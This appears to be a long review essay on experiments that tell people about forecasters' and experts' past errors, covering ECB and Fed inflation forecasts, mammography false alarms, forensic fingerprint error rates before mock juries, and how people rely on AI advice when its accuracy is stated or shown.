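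Opinion polls show that trust in central banks falls quickly and recovers slowly (Ehrmann, 2024, *Trust in Central Banks*). In the ECB's first decade, the share of people who tended to trust it exceeded the share who tended not to by about 20 to 30 percentage points. After the financial and sovereign debt crises, the balance fell to around −20, and by 2023 it still hadn't returned to its earlier level. But people had many other reasons to lose trust in those years, including unemployment and failing banks, so we can't infer from the polls how long the public remembers a bad forecast.

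### Explaining the misses and comparing the bank with its peers

McMahon and Rholes also tested whether a bank with a worsening record could persuade people to rely on it again. Participants saw the improving bank, then the steady one, then the worsening one, and the analysis included 679 of them. The worsening bank's new forecast came with one of six statements, written as if by the Federal Reserve.

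The control statement described in general terms how the Fed uses interest rates and forecasts, and included a caveat that forecasts are never perfect. A second version added two sentences, an admission that the bank's forecasts had been too low over the last year and its best guess that inflation would fall in the next quarter. The other four versions kept both sentences and added a reason for the misses and a comparison with other forecasters. The reason was either the pandemic and its supply shortages or the bank's mistake of keeping interest rates too low for too long.

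| What the statement added to the control text | Change in update rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Recent forecasts too low; inflation expected to fall | +30 |
| The same, with the pandemic as the reason and better accuracy than peers | +28 |
| The same, with the pandemic as the reason and worse accuracy than peers | +23 |
| The same, with the bank's own policy as the reason and better accuracy than peers | +21 |
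| The same, with the bank's own policy as the reason and worse accuracy than peers | +21 |

All five statements raised reliance significantly. The margins of error are about 16 points either way, so the differences between the statements could easily be due to chance. Adding explanations or comparisons to the two plain sentences had no detectable further effect, and it made no clear difference whether the bank blamed the pandemic or itself.

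In the table, both statements admitting that the central bank had performed worse than other forecasters raised the update rate by more than 20 points. This doesn't support the claim in McMahon and Rholes's introduction that such an admission wipes out the benefit of communicating. The claim fits only the bias-corrected calculation, in which the update rate was 44% for banks that had done better than their peers and 10% for those that had done worse. That calculation uses the same half-point correction as before, so the peer effect is much less certain than the introduction implies.

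The success of the two plain sentences is more surprising. McMahon and Rholes describe them as repeating what participants could already see on the chart, but the summary next to the chart gave only the size of the misses, while the new text put their direction into words. Someone who learns that a bank has been forecasting too low has a reason to add to its next forecast, which would reduce the measured update rate in this history. Instead the rate rose by 30 points. Admitting the error didn't discourage people from using the forecasts, but the same text also repeated which way the bank expected inflation to go, so there's no way to tell which of the two sentences raised the rate.

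Relying more on the forecast did not make participants much more accurate. The group that read only the two extra sentences earned an average of 71 cents for their first estimates and 75 for their revised ones, while the control group went from 70 to 69. The experiment took place in May 2022, when the latest US inflation reading was 8.2%, and participants may have been reacting to the real Fed and pandemic as well as to the invented record.

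Some central banks already explain their forecast errors publicly. Ehrmann describes how the ECB published detailed analyses of what caused its large forecast errors after the pandemic, and cites McMahon and Rholes's results as a sign that such communication might help. Those results support commenting on recent errors and the outlook, but they provide no evidence that a thorough explanation works better than a brief admission.

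### Telling households how accurate the ECB had been

Bulutay studied a real central bank with a real audience. In September 2022, he added an experiment to the monthly household survey of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The analysis covers 4,863 people. They first estimated euro-area inflation in 2024 and then received one of four sets of information at random:

- the growth of Germany's population, as a control;
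- the ECB's forecast that inflation would fall to 2.3% by the end of 2024;
- the same forecast, plus the fact that ECB forecasts had missed by less than one percentage point on average between 2001 and 2021;
- the same forecast and fact, but only after guessing the size of the average miss.

Everyone then gave the lowest and highest inflation rates they thought possible for 2024. Bulutay treated the midpoint as each person's new estimate and the width of the range as their uncertainty. People in the control group also seemed to update. Their answers moved about a third of the way towards 2%, the population figure they had read, although it had nothing to do with inflation. The change in question format may have caused some of this movement, and any small number on the screen might have influenced some people.

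| Information | Extra share of the gap closed, compared with control | Average width of range |
|---|---|---|
| Population growth (control) | – | 6.4 points |
| Forecast | 22 percentage points | 5.3 points |
| Forecast and average miss | 21 percentage points | 5.1 points |
| Guess first, then forecast and average miss | 25 percentage points | 4.9 points |

Nearly all of the effect came from the forecast itself. Adding the average miss made no detectable difference to people's estimates or their uncertainty. Compared with people who saw only the forecast, those who had to guess first moved their estimates about 3 percentage points further, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.08). Their average range was also about 0.4 points narrower, and the evidence for this effect on uncertainty is stronger (p = 0.001).

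According to Bulutay, guessing helps because people notice the correct figure when it exposes their own mistake. Someone who has just answered "2 to 3 points" learns something from reading "less than one", but might have skimmed past that number without guessing first. When the misses are smaller than people assumed, disclosing them gives people a reason to rely on the forecast more. But answering a question about forecast accuracy could also make people read the next screen more carefully, whatever they had guessed. No group guessed without receiving the answer, and Bulutay doesn't report whether the people with the worst guesses revised their estimates the most. Either result would help to separate the two explanations.

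Only 13.5% of respondents chose the correct range for the ECB's forecast errors. Random clicking would have put about 25% there, so the result does point to real pessimism about the forecasts. But the correct range, 0 to 1 points, was the lowest of the four options, so every wrong answer overstated the errors. The most popular answer, with 43%, was the next range up, so many of these people may not have been far off.

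Disclosure also had a small effect on trust, which respondents rated from 0 to 10. The two groups that learned the average miss reported 0.049 standard deviations more trust in the ECB than the group that saw only the forecast. Bulutay estimates that one standard deviation more trust lowers expected inflation by 0.56 percentage points. At that rate, an increase of 0.049 standard deviations would lower it by about 0.03 points, which is too small to matter much to a central bank.

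A month later, when 57% of the participants answered the survey again, the gain in trust had disappeared. People in the group that had guessed first were about 3 percentage points less likely than the control group to plan more spending on major purchases, and the difference for clothing was similar. These differences barely meet the loosest conventional standard of statistical significance, and Bulutay found no effect on several other outcomes.

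The biggest limitation is that the record stopped at 2021, just before central banks failed, substantially and persistently by Ehrmann's account, to predict the surge in inflation. If German households judge forecasters mainly by their latest results, as the Americans in McMahon and Rholes's experiment seemed to do, an average that leaves out the latest year won't influence them much. This could be one reason stating the average had so little effect. A record that included 2022 would have been more relevant to the households, but it might well have lowered their reliance on the forecast. The people who did respond became more certain about future inflation because of a record that omitted the ECB's most recent large error.

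### A forecast next to current inflation

Bulutay's second experiment, in September 2023, came closer to showing people an individual forecast error. The 3,643 respondents in the analysis said what they expected inflation to be in 2023 and guessed the ECB's December 2022 forecast for that year. Most thought the ECB's forecast was too low, and they trusted the ECB less to begin with, by about 0.24 standard deviations, than people who thought the forecast would be exactly right. People who thought it was too high did not trust the ECB less. This is a correlation, and distrust of the ECB could just as well have led people to guess that its forecast was too low.

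Respondents then learned the actual forecast of 6.3%, the latest inflation rate of 5.3%, both or neither. Afterwards they rated six statements about the ECB, for example about its honesty and whether it would ensure stable prices over the next three years. Bulutay averaged these ratings to measure trust:

| Information | Change in trust, compared with no information (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
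| Latest inflation rate | +0.041 |
| Forecast | +0.081 |
| Both | +0.035 |

Only the forecast on its own had a statistically significant effect. This information might help because most people had suspected the ECB of being too optimistic and now learned that it had forecast fairly high inflation. The rating for the statement about stable prices rose the most.

Showing the current inflation rate next to the forecast cancelled much of the gain in the ECB's reputation. Bulutay suggests that the two numbers together may have revealed a forecast error, because with inflation at 5.3%, a forecast of 6.3% looked one percentage point too high. People who had expected the ECB to underestimate inflation would then have learned that it could overestimate it too.

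This interpretation may be wrong. The effects of showing the forecast alone and showing both numbers differ by 0.046 standard deviations, which could be chance given the margins of error that Bulutay reports. The ECB's actual error was also still unknown, because the forecast was for the end of 2023 and the 5.3% was the inflation rate for the year to July. Finally, respondents gave no new inflation estimates after receiving the information, so the experiment measured only trust. They may have used the forecast just as much when they saw both numbers.

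### Newer experiments

The closest follow-up to these studies is *Anchors aweigh?* by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, which the Bank of England published in July 2026. Its main experiment collected about 1,600 observations from a representative British sample, with each participant completing two rounds. Participants first saw twelve years of inflation figures and a central bank's forecasts of them, then predicted inflation for the next three years. They could revise their predictions after seeing the bank's new forecast, after learning that this forecast had been wrong in its first year, and after seeing an updated forecast. The researchers randomised the size and direction of the error.

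To see how closely people followed the bank, McMahon and colleagues counted how many predictions for the last year were within half a percentage point of the best possible forecast:

| Stage | Share within half a point |
|---|---|
| After seeing the past record | 65% |
| After the bank's forecast | 90% |
| After the miss | 65% |
| After the updated forecast | 84% |

Only part of the drop back to 65% can be a loss of trust, because the surprise in the first year also changed what the best forecast was, and participants hadn't yet seen the bank's new one. A fairer comparison is between 90% and 84%, since in both cases participants had just received a forecast. The miss may have made some of them less willing to follow the bank again, but every participant saw a miss of some kind, so there is no group with an accurate first-year forecast to compare them with.

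In some misses, inflation moved away from the level that the bank had forecast for the last year. When such a miss was large and inflation came in too high, people's predictions were about 0.29 percentage points further from the best forecast than after other misses. Once people had seen the updated forecast, the difference was only 0.03 points and no longer significant. People reacted much more strongly to the worsening bank, where they closed just 11% of the gap. The designs differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but people may well forgive one large miss after a long record more easily than four in a row in the same direction.

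Two other surveys of German households tested related information, but neither disclosed past forecast errors, so neither repeats Bulutay's comparison of the same forecast with and without them. In Nghiem's experiment with 4,000 people in early 2023, an inflation projection did more to anchor expectations than the ECB's inflation target or a statement by its president. The projection seems to have worked without a track record, much as the ECB's forecast did for most of Bulutay's respondents. Schneider (2025), in *Revisiting the Monetary Policy Response to the 2021-2022 Inflation Surge*, registered a survey of about 3,000 households, some of whom were to learn the average inflation rate since 1999 along with the latest one. That is a record of how well the ECB has kept inflation near its target, and a bank could do well on it while forecasting badly.

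## Experiments that state error rates for medical and forensic judgments

An inflation forecast can be slightly off, but a positive cancer test or a fingerprint match is either right or wrong, so the record of such judgments is usually given as an error rate. As in the earlier clinic example, patients need to know how common the disease is, as well as the test's false-positive rate, to work out how likely a positive result is to be wrong. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (2023) gives an example in which 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and mammograms detect 90% of cancers and wrongly flag 9% of women without cancer. The middle row of the table shows the results for 10,000 women screened.

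The rarer the disease, the less a positive result means, even though the test is equally good in every row here:

| Women with cancer (of 10,000) | Correct positives | False positives | Chance that a positive result is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 899 | 1% |
| 100 | 90 | 891 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 53% |

For the women in the middle row, a positive result has a 9% chance of being right. A patient who reads that the test has a 9% false-positive rate could easily think that chance is 91%.

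Counts of people, which psychologists call natural frequencies, are easier to use than percentages, but most people still get the answer wrong. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which about 24% of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Most physicians can't do the calculation either. A patient would probably learn more from the last column of the table than from the false-positive rate, if the figure comes from people at similar risk.

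### Patients who read about errors and patients who suffer them

Few medical experiments seem to have tested what patients do with a stated error rate. The closest is *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests* (2024), a randomised online experiment on telling people that these tests are imperfect. The researchers asked people what they would do instead of observing what they did, and they think their sample was probably too small to detect some real effects. They also suspect the message would have worked better if it had explained why the tests miss infections. If people in such an experiment seem to ignore the error rate, that is weak evidence that patients would ignore it too.

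Other medical experiments concern uncertainty in general. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read about a trial of whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. The researchers varied the wording about how certain the evidence was and whether readers saw a margin of error. A margin of error shows how precise one trial's result is, not how often earlier results of the same kind turned out to be wrong.

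There is more evidence on patients who experience an error themselves. For *“False Alarm” Mammography Results*, Kahn and Luce (2003) ran three experiments with women in the mammography waiting room of a university hospital. They asked some women to imagine a result that suggested cancer, followed by a more accurate test that ruled it out, and others to imagine two normal results. Research assistants handed out the results in envelopes to add realism. The experiments therefore test the effect of experiencing an error, not of disclosing an error rate.

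In the first experiment, with 64 women, those who imagined a false alarm thought the test had a higher false-positive rate. In the second, with 97 women, those who imagined one felt more stress, were less likely to believe that a positive mammogram indicates cancer, and had weaker intentions to return for regular screening.

Doubting a positive mammogram can be reasonable, because by Kahn and Luce's figures 80% to 90% of abnormal screening mammograms are false alarms. Women's weaker intention to return for screening is more worrying, because a false alarm is a poor reason to give up a test that still finds most cancers, even if it reminds them of a real drawback of screening.

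After the first alarming result, some women also read that a positive mammogram isn't definitive and that mammography is only a first step. This text reduced stress among women who had a false alarm and made them more willing to return. It implied that the test makes errors but gave no error rate. A text about breast self-examination helped in the same way, so the women may have responded to reassurance or a sense of control rather than to the information about errors.

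People who are told a test's error rate may still overreact when they receive a wrong result themselves. Luce and Kahn (1999) found in four earlier laboratory experiments, reported in *Avoidance Or Vigilance?*, that a false positive made people think a test was less accurate even when its error rates were held constant. One more false alarm should hardly change people's estimate of a rate that comes from thousands of tests, but it may make them doubt that the rate applies to them.

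Evidence from real screening is mixed on whether false positives discourage women from returning. DeFrank and colleagues (2012) found that among women whose physicians hadn't advised regular screening in the past year, 18% failed to keep up with screening after a false positive, compared with 7% after a normal result. Among women whose physicians had advised it, the figures were 7% and 10%, a difference that could be chance. Kahn and Luce mention a state registry in which women with a false positive were more likely to return than women with a normal result. Patient Care's *A false positive breast cancer screening result discourages future mammography* reports that a 2024 study by Miglioretti and colleagues found the opposite. None of these comparisons is randomised, and women who get false positives may differ from other women in their health or the care they receive.

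### Jurors who hear that a method makes mistakes

Mock-jury experiments can isolate the effect of disclosure better because researchers can keep the fingerprint match the same and change only what jurors hear about errors. But the crimes are invented, so no match is actually right or wrong. The experiments can therefore show whether jurors give less weight to a less accurate examiner, but not whether they reject the matches that are wrong.

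*How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2013) reports two experiments. In the first, 1,252 people, mostly from the United States and India, read about a suspect in a shop robbery and rated the likelihood of guilt from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning even odds. The average rating was 3.2 without fingerprint evidence and about 4.4 when the examiner simply reported a match. Adding strong claims of certainty made no significant difference. The average was 4.6 when the examiner put the chance of two people sharing a fingerprint at one in 10 to the 86th power.

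When the examiner instead added that the print might have come from someone else, the rating fell to 3.5, which wasn't significantly higher than the rating with no fingerprint. If participants took this as a caveat that applies to every match, they overreacted. But they may have thought the examiner had doubts about this particular print, in which case ignoring the match was more reasonable.

The second experiment, with 689 Americans, used more careful wording. In one version, the examiner claimed never to have made a mistake and called the chance of a wrong match infinitesimal. In the other, the examiner said that studies had found that examiners sometimes make mistakes, and that the defendant might not be the source of the print. The average guilt rating was 5.4 with the first statement and 4.9 with the second, compared with 3.3 without fingerprint evidence. The fingerprint evidence therefore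 raised ratings by about a quarter less with the second statement than with the first. Some of this difference may be due to the first statement raising ratings, since no group heard about the match without either statement.

"Sometimes" could mean one match in ten or one in 100,000, so jurors couldn't tell how much weight the match deserved. In *Juror Certainty about Firearms Evidence* (2025), a cross-examination that mentioned general criticism of firearms evidence also made jurors less certain. Hearing that courts routinely admit such evidence didn't restore their certainty.

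*Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022) reports experiments in which participants, nearly all from England, read about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill that matched the defendant's. They also read how a group of examiners had done on 100 pairs of prints from the same person and 100 pairs from different people. In the most accurate version, the examiners judged 99 of each correctly. The first experiment had 738 participants and varied the examiners' accuracy from 50% to 99%. Participants thought the print was more likely to be the defendant's when the examiners were more accurate.

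The second experiment, with 499 participants, included a group that read nothing about accuracy. This group read only a likelihood ratio, a statement that the similarity between the prints was 5.5 million times more likely if they came from the same person than if they came from different people. Two other groups read the same statement together with the examiners' record:

| Record shown with the likelihood ratio | Chance that the print is the defendant's (average rating, 0–100) | Chance that the defendant is guilty (average rating, 0–100) |
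|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 70 |
| 99% accurate | 90 | 74 |
| 63% accurate | 66 | 62 |

The poor record significantly lowered both ratings, but the excellent record did not significantly raise either. The earlier theory predicts this pattern for people who already assume that examiners are very accurate.

The ratings for the print are close to the stated accuracy, but some participants may have simply copied that number onto the scale from 0 to 100. The guilt ratings are harder to copy, and they changed much less. If an examiner declares a match for 63 of 100 true pairs and 37 of 100 false ones, a match is very weak evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the print is the defendant's by only 1.7. A match from an examiner with 99% accuracy multiplies them by 99. The guilt ratings for these two records differ by only 12 points. They should differ less than the ratings for the print, since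 the defendant could have touched the windowsill without committing the murder, but it's hard to say how much less.

A 1995 experiment by Koehler and colleagues seems to contradict this result. Participants read that the probability of a human error leading to an incorrect report was about 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50, and neither figure affected their verdicts. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that this single sentence was too brief and that people respond more when they learn where an error rate comes from. That may be right, but the size of the rates could also explain much of the difference. Koehler's higher rate was 2%, compared with 37% for the poor record in the newer experiment. Ribeiro and colleagues' participants hardly responded to an error rate of 1%, even with the full explanation.

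People may also underestimate how much a small error rate matters next to an enormous likelihood ratio. Garrett and Mitchell, in *The Proficiency of Experts* (2018), describe a DNA case in which the South Carolina Supreme Court ruled that an analyst's withheld proficiency-test results were not material. The court reasoned that even if the laboratory's error rate reduced the odds by 90%, they would still be 1 in 450 million. But a laboratory can report a false match by mixing up two samples, however rare the DNA profile is. If it did so once in 1,000 comparisons, the chance of a false match would be about 1 in 1,000, and the profile's rarity would barely affect it.

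Another mock-jury experiment suggests that the effect of an error rate depends on what people believed beforehand. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 2020), 897 people considered a robbery case in which only a fingerprint or a voice comparison linked the defendant to the crime. Some participants read general jury instructions, and others read instructions that included error rates. According to a 2020 summary of the study by CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, the error rates reduced guilty votes when the expert declared a definite fingerprint match. They made no difference for voice comparison, which jurors trusted less from the start, or when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio, perhaps because that already sounded less certain than a match.

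Jurors face the same arithmetic as patients when they interpret an error rate. In a real test that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, examiners declared a match for 409 of 444 pairs from the same person and for 3 of 444 pairs from different people. Only 3 of their 412 matches (0.7%) were wrong, but half of the pairs in the test came from the same person. If only one comparison in a hundred involved the right person, examiners with the same error rates would be wrong in about 42% of their matches. Jurors therefore also need to know how the police found the suspect. A match is stronger evidence if other evidence already points to that person than if the police compared the print with those of many people who had no connection to the crime.

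### Records of individual examiners and surgeons

The error rates above describe a method or a group of examiners, but some examiners are much less accurate than others. A juror might therefore prefer to know how accurate the testifying examiner has been. Laboratories can measure this with blind proficiency tests, in which examiners analyze samples without knowing that they are being tested.

Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020), in *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, gave 1,398 Americans a trial transcript in which an examiner matched a fingerprint or a bite mark to the defendant. Depending on the version, the examiner had made no mistakes on blind tests in the past year, had made six, claimed to be highly proficient but gave no proof, or didn't mention proficiency. Six mistakes led to fewer convictions than not mentioning proficiency, but a perfect record didn't lead to more. In a second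 experiment with 1,420 people, a perfect record increased convictions, and a defence lawyer's cross-examination was more damaging when the examiner had made six mistakes.

Even so, 65% of participants who heard from that examiner voted to convict in the first experiment, and 71% did in the second. CSAFE's *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* (2020) concludes that fears of a low score ruining an examiner are largely overblown. Whether jurors gave the examiner too much weight depends partly on how many tests the six mistakes came from, since six mistakes in 20 tests is a much worse record than six in 2,000.

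The scores changed participants' opinions of the examiner but not of the method. That makes sense for a single person's mistakes, but jurors who hear only about one examiner's good record may continue to overestimate the method. CSAFE warns that laboratories could gain an advantage by disclosing only high scores.

The University of Virginia School of Law describes a similar study by Garrett and Mitchell with more than 1,400 people, who gave more weight to examiners with better proficiency results. Those who heard nothing about proficiency gave the testimony about as much weight as those who heard that the examiner was highly proficient. Participants in the study didn't distinguish between false matches and missed matches.

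This distinction matters when the examiner has declared a match. Suppose two examiners each take a test with 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs, and each makes ten mistakes. The first misses ten real matches and never declares a false one, so all 90 declared matches are correct. The second finds every real match but also declares ten false ones, so 10 of 110 declared matches are wrong. Jurors should trust a match from the first examiner more, although both have an error rate of 5%.

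Surgeons' published results are the nearest medical equivalent. In 2004, the Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery in Great Britain and Ireland published the mortality rates of all consultants performing adult heart surgery. *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* traces the policy to the scandal over children's deaths after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. *Strong Public Desire for Quality and Price Transparency in Shoulder Arthroplasty* reports an American survey of 498 people, 96% of whom thought patients considering a shoulder replacement should have access to surgeons' outcomes and complication rates.

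It's less clear that patients would use surgeons' records. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* cites a survey of cardiologists who said they don't discuss heart surgeons' published scores with patients, even after two decades of public reporting. *Should Informed Consent for Cancer Treatment Include a Discussion about Hospital Outcome Disparities?* cites Finlayson and colleagues, who found that many patients would go against their doctor's advice and choose a hospital with worse-than-average outcomes. These surveys can't show how much a surgeon's record would change a patient's choice. To measure that, researchers would have to show the record to some patients and not to others.

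A surgeon's mortality rate differs from an error rate because patients can die even when the surgeon makes no mistake, and surgeons who accept the sickest patients usually lose more of them. Publishing mortality rates could also encourage surgeons and hospitals to turn away risky cases, which would lower their rates without improving their surgery.

Chance also makes individual records hard to interpret. A surgeon who performs 100 operations a year, each with a 2% risk of death, will have no deaths in about one year out of eight and five or more in about one year out of twenty, with no change in skill. An examiner who makes no mistakes on 20 test comparisons could still have a true error rate as high as 14%. An error rate for the whole method is based on many more cases, but it may not apply to the person whose judgment the patient or juror has to assess.

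Experts also disagree about how to measure the method's error rate. Garrett and Mitchell argue that many proficiency tests are too easy, and quote the head of a company that sells them: "Easy tests are favored by the community." Undark (2026) describes a dispute over a 2025 paper on firearms evidence that compared blind tests inside one laboratory with studies of examiners from many agencies. Weller, whose testimony the paper quoted, called this "comparing apples to oranges", and the journal has opened an investigation into the paper. Until experts agree on which tests resemble real casework, two courts could give jurors quite different error rates for the same kind of evidence.

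## Experiments that state or chart an AI system's accuracy

Studies of AI advice, unlike the mock-jury experiments, usually have a correct answer to every question, so researchers can count how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

### Algorithm aversion and stated accuracy

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than a human. They called this algorithm aversion. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, note that people penalise an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human adviser's. The finding concerns errors people saw happen, so we can't infer from it how they would react to a written error rate.

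Yin and colleagues (2019) compared stated accuracy, the figure people read before they use a model, with observed accuracy, how often they see the model get things right. Both affected people's trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on the accuracy people then observed. Jones and colleagues mention several experiments in which people relied more on systems that researchers had described as more accurate. Telling people about a system's accuracy can therefore raise reliance as well as lower it.

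Later work showed that algorithm aversion is far from universal. In a follow-up study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) recommends this study. Logg and colleagues (2019) described "algorithm appreciation", where people prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's.

In one experiment, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) studied a model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy and its confidence in each prediction. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment as showing that confidence had minimal impact on trust compared with the other two. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that confidence significantly influences whether people follow a prediction. Both summaries could be right if the effect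 of confidence was real but small.

The term "algorithm aversion" is also now used more loosely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies it to any rejection of correct advice, and reports rates of 45.1% among the American public and 44.4% at the US Military Academy at West Point. The study acknowledges that some of these people may have just been confident in their first answer. These rates don't measure how people react to an algorithm's past errors.

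### Different error rates, different bids

Anthis and colleagues randomly assigned 577 American participants to watch an AI tool fail at one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants then read a summary of the results, including the percentage of errors. After that, they could bid to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves, and earned $0.50 for each success. The best bid was therefore $0.50 multiplied by the chance of success.

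| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Best bid if the tool keeps succeeding at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but they responded weakly, as they did to the central banks with steady records. The best bid falls by 20 cents between the top and bottom rows, while the actual bids fell by 6 cents. Ten attempts are a short record, so it is reasonable to lower the bid by somewhat less than 20 cents. But someone who began with no idea of the tool's accuracy and applied Bayes' rule would still lower it by about 17 cents.

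The bids fell furthest short for the most accurate tool. This could be underreliance, or people may have doubted their own ability to write a good prompt. Everyone saw a record that included errors, so we can't tell from this experiment whether showing errors discourages people from using a tool.

Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to be more damaging than failures on hard ones, because failing at easy tasks makes a tool seem less predictable. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because participants bid before seeing what the tool produced, they could not accept its good diagrams and reject its bad ones.

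### A chart of the AI's record and the user's own

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested a chart of past performance. Their 108 participants chose which of two pictured meals would better keep a diabetic person's blood sugar stable. They answered 20 such questions, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six kinds of additional support (18 people each). One group saw a bar chart of how many past questions the AI and the participant had each got right and wrong. The other groups got a written explanation, labelled pictures, confidence levels, a request to rate their own and the AI's confidence, or questions to make them reflect.

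Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that performance charts "significantly enhanced" people's accuracy. In their results section, however, they report p = 0.092 for the chart, which is above their threshold of 0.05, and call it borderline. They also write in the abstract that some of the support improved trust, but they report in the results that trust didn't increase in any group.

The paper reports that the chart significantly increased engagement (p = 0.009), but its table shows engagement falling from 0.456 to 0.394. The 0.456 is also odd, because it comes from the phase in which all six groups saw only the AI's suggestion, and the other groups' figures in that phase lie between 0.07 and 0.18. Chance can't plausibly explain such a gap between groups treated the same way, so the engagement result is hard to rely on.

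The table and text also disagree about which group's trust fell significantly. In the table, the chart group's average trust fell from 5.1 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.032). The text gives that p-value for the group that answered reflective questions and describes the chart group's fall as slight and not significant. Chen and colleagues seem to have swapped the two groups in either the table or the text. Trust fell in both groups, so the chart probably didn't make people trust the AI more.

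Even without these inconsistencies, an experiment with 18 people could reliably have detected only a very large effect. Chen and colleagues chose this number because it gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of r = 0.60, and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.5 large. If the chart's effect on accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the margin of error on the average gain is about 5 points either way. An experiment of this size would then miss a true gain of 3 points about four times out of five.

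A p-value of 0.092 means that if the chart had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about 9% of such experiments. Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of support, and if none of them worked, there would be a 44% chance of at least one p-value this low. Every group also received something new in the last phase, so the experiment did not measure how much people would have improved just by looking at the meals again. The result is compatible with the chart helping, having no effect or even doing slight harm.

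The best evidence that people followed wrong suggestions comes from all six groups combined, after participants had seen the AI's suggestion but before they saw the additional support for that question. The table covers the cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

| AI's suggestion | Disagreements | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 481 | 200 (42%) |
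| Wrong | 203 | 94 (46%) |

People switched to wrong suggestions about as readily as to right ones, which Chen and colleagues interpret as overreliance. But underreliance led to more errors, since participants rejected right advice 281 times and switched to wrong advice 94 times. The AI's suggestions raised their accuracy from 65% to 68%, and they would have reached 78% by following every one.

The chart apparently didn't help people judge which suggestions to follow, which is unsurprising because it showed only totals. Chen and colleagues measured how much more often people followed right suggestions than wrong ones, and this difference shrank slightly, but not significantly, after the chart appeared. They don't report the two rates separately for the chart group.

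In the same experiment, showing participants confidence levels worked better. These participants' accuracy rose significantly (p = 0.004), and they got better at following the AI when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. But they also saw an estimate of their own chance of choosing correctly, and the model that produced it had been given the right answer, so the estimate could have contained hints that no real user would get.

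### Debugging an AI

Another way to disclose errors is to make people look for them. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI gave advice and highlighted the words that had influenced it. Participants judged the reviews in batches of ten, eight and then ten. In the middle batch, three of the four groups had to "debug" the AI by correcting its highlights and saying whether its advice was right, and they learned the correct answer after each review. The fourth group judged those eight reviews in the usual way, without feedback.

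He and colleagues hoped that debugging would make people better at spotting bad advice. Instead, people relied on the AI slightly less when it was right and slightly more when it was wrong. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 38% of the time before debugging and 30% afterwards. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they switched 36% of the time before and 39% afterwards. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, although the AI was right about 80% of the reviews in both sets of ten.

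He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people underestimate it. The group that debugged the worst examples first had the largest drop in following right advice, from 43% to 29%. However, the changes in reliance didn't differ significantly among the four groups, including the one that did no debugging. Fatigue may have played a part, since participants took an average of 51 minutes to complete a study meant to take 30. The figures for wrong advice are especially noisy because the AI was wrong on only two of the ten reviews in each set.

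If debugging did reduce reliance, the choice of examples may be the reason. The AI was wrong about four of the eight debugging reviews, but only two of the ten in an ordinary set. He and colleagues wanted to show its strengths and weaknesses equally, but a participant who took the examples as typical would have concluded that the AI was no better than chance. Relying on it less would then have been a sensible response to misleading examples, rather than the overreaction to an accurate record that algorithm aversion usually means.

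Before debugging, participants thought the AI had been right on six reviews out of ten, when it had been right on eight, and debugging hardly changed this estimate. Because accuracy on a test set may not hold for later cases, He and colleagues deliberately didn't state the AI's accuracy. In this experiment, though, telling participants that the AI was right on eight reviews out of ten would have been true, and it would have corrected their pessimism more directly than showing them eight examples chosen to include four failures.

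### Being told that an AI is right 76% of the time

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) told 27 master's students that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. The students then solved puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a visual pattern. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone and 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. An explanation of the answer made them more confident but no more accurate.

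All 27 students saw the AI's accuracy, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of disclosing it, though the gap between 50% and 76% may suggest that they ignored good advice. In the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, which included a group that didn't know the AI's accuracy, disclosure made little difference.

The 76% figure in the puzzle experiment was also a rough average of two AI models' accuracy. A specialised model had scored 87.9% on a large test set, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, had solved 10 of 16 puzzles (62.5%). Each student worked with one model and then the other, so the figure was too low when they used the specialised model and too high when they used Claude.

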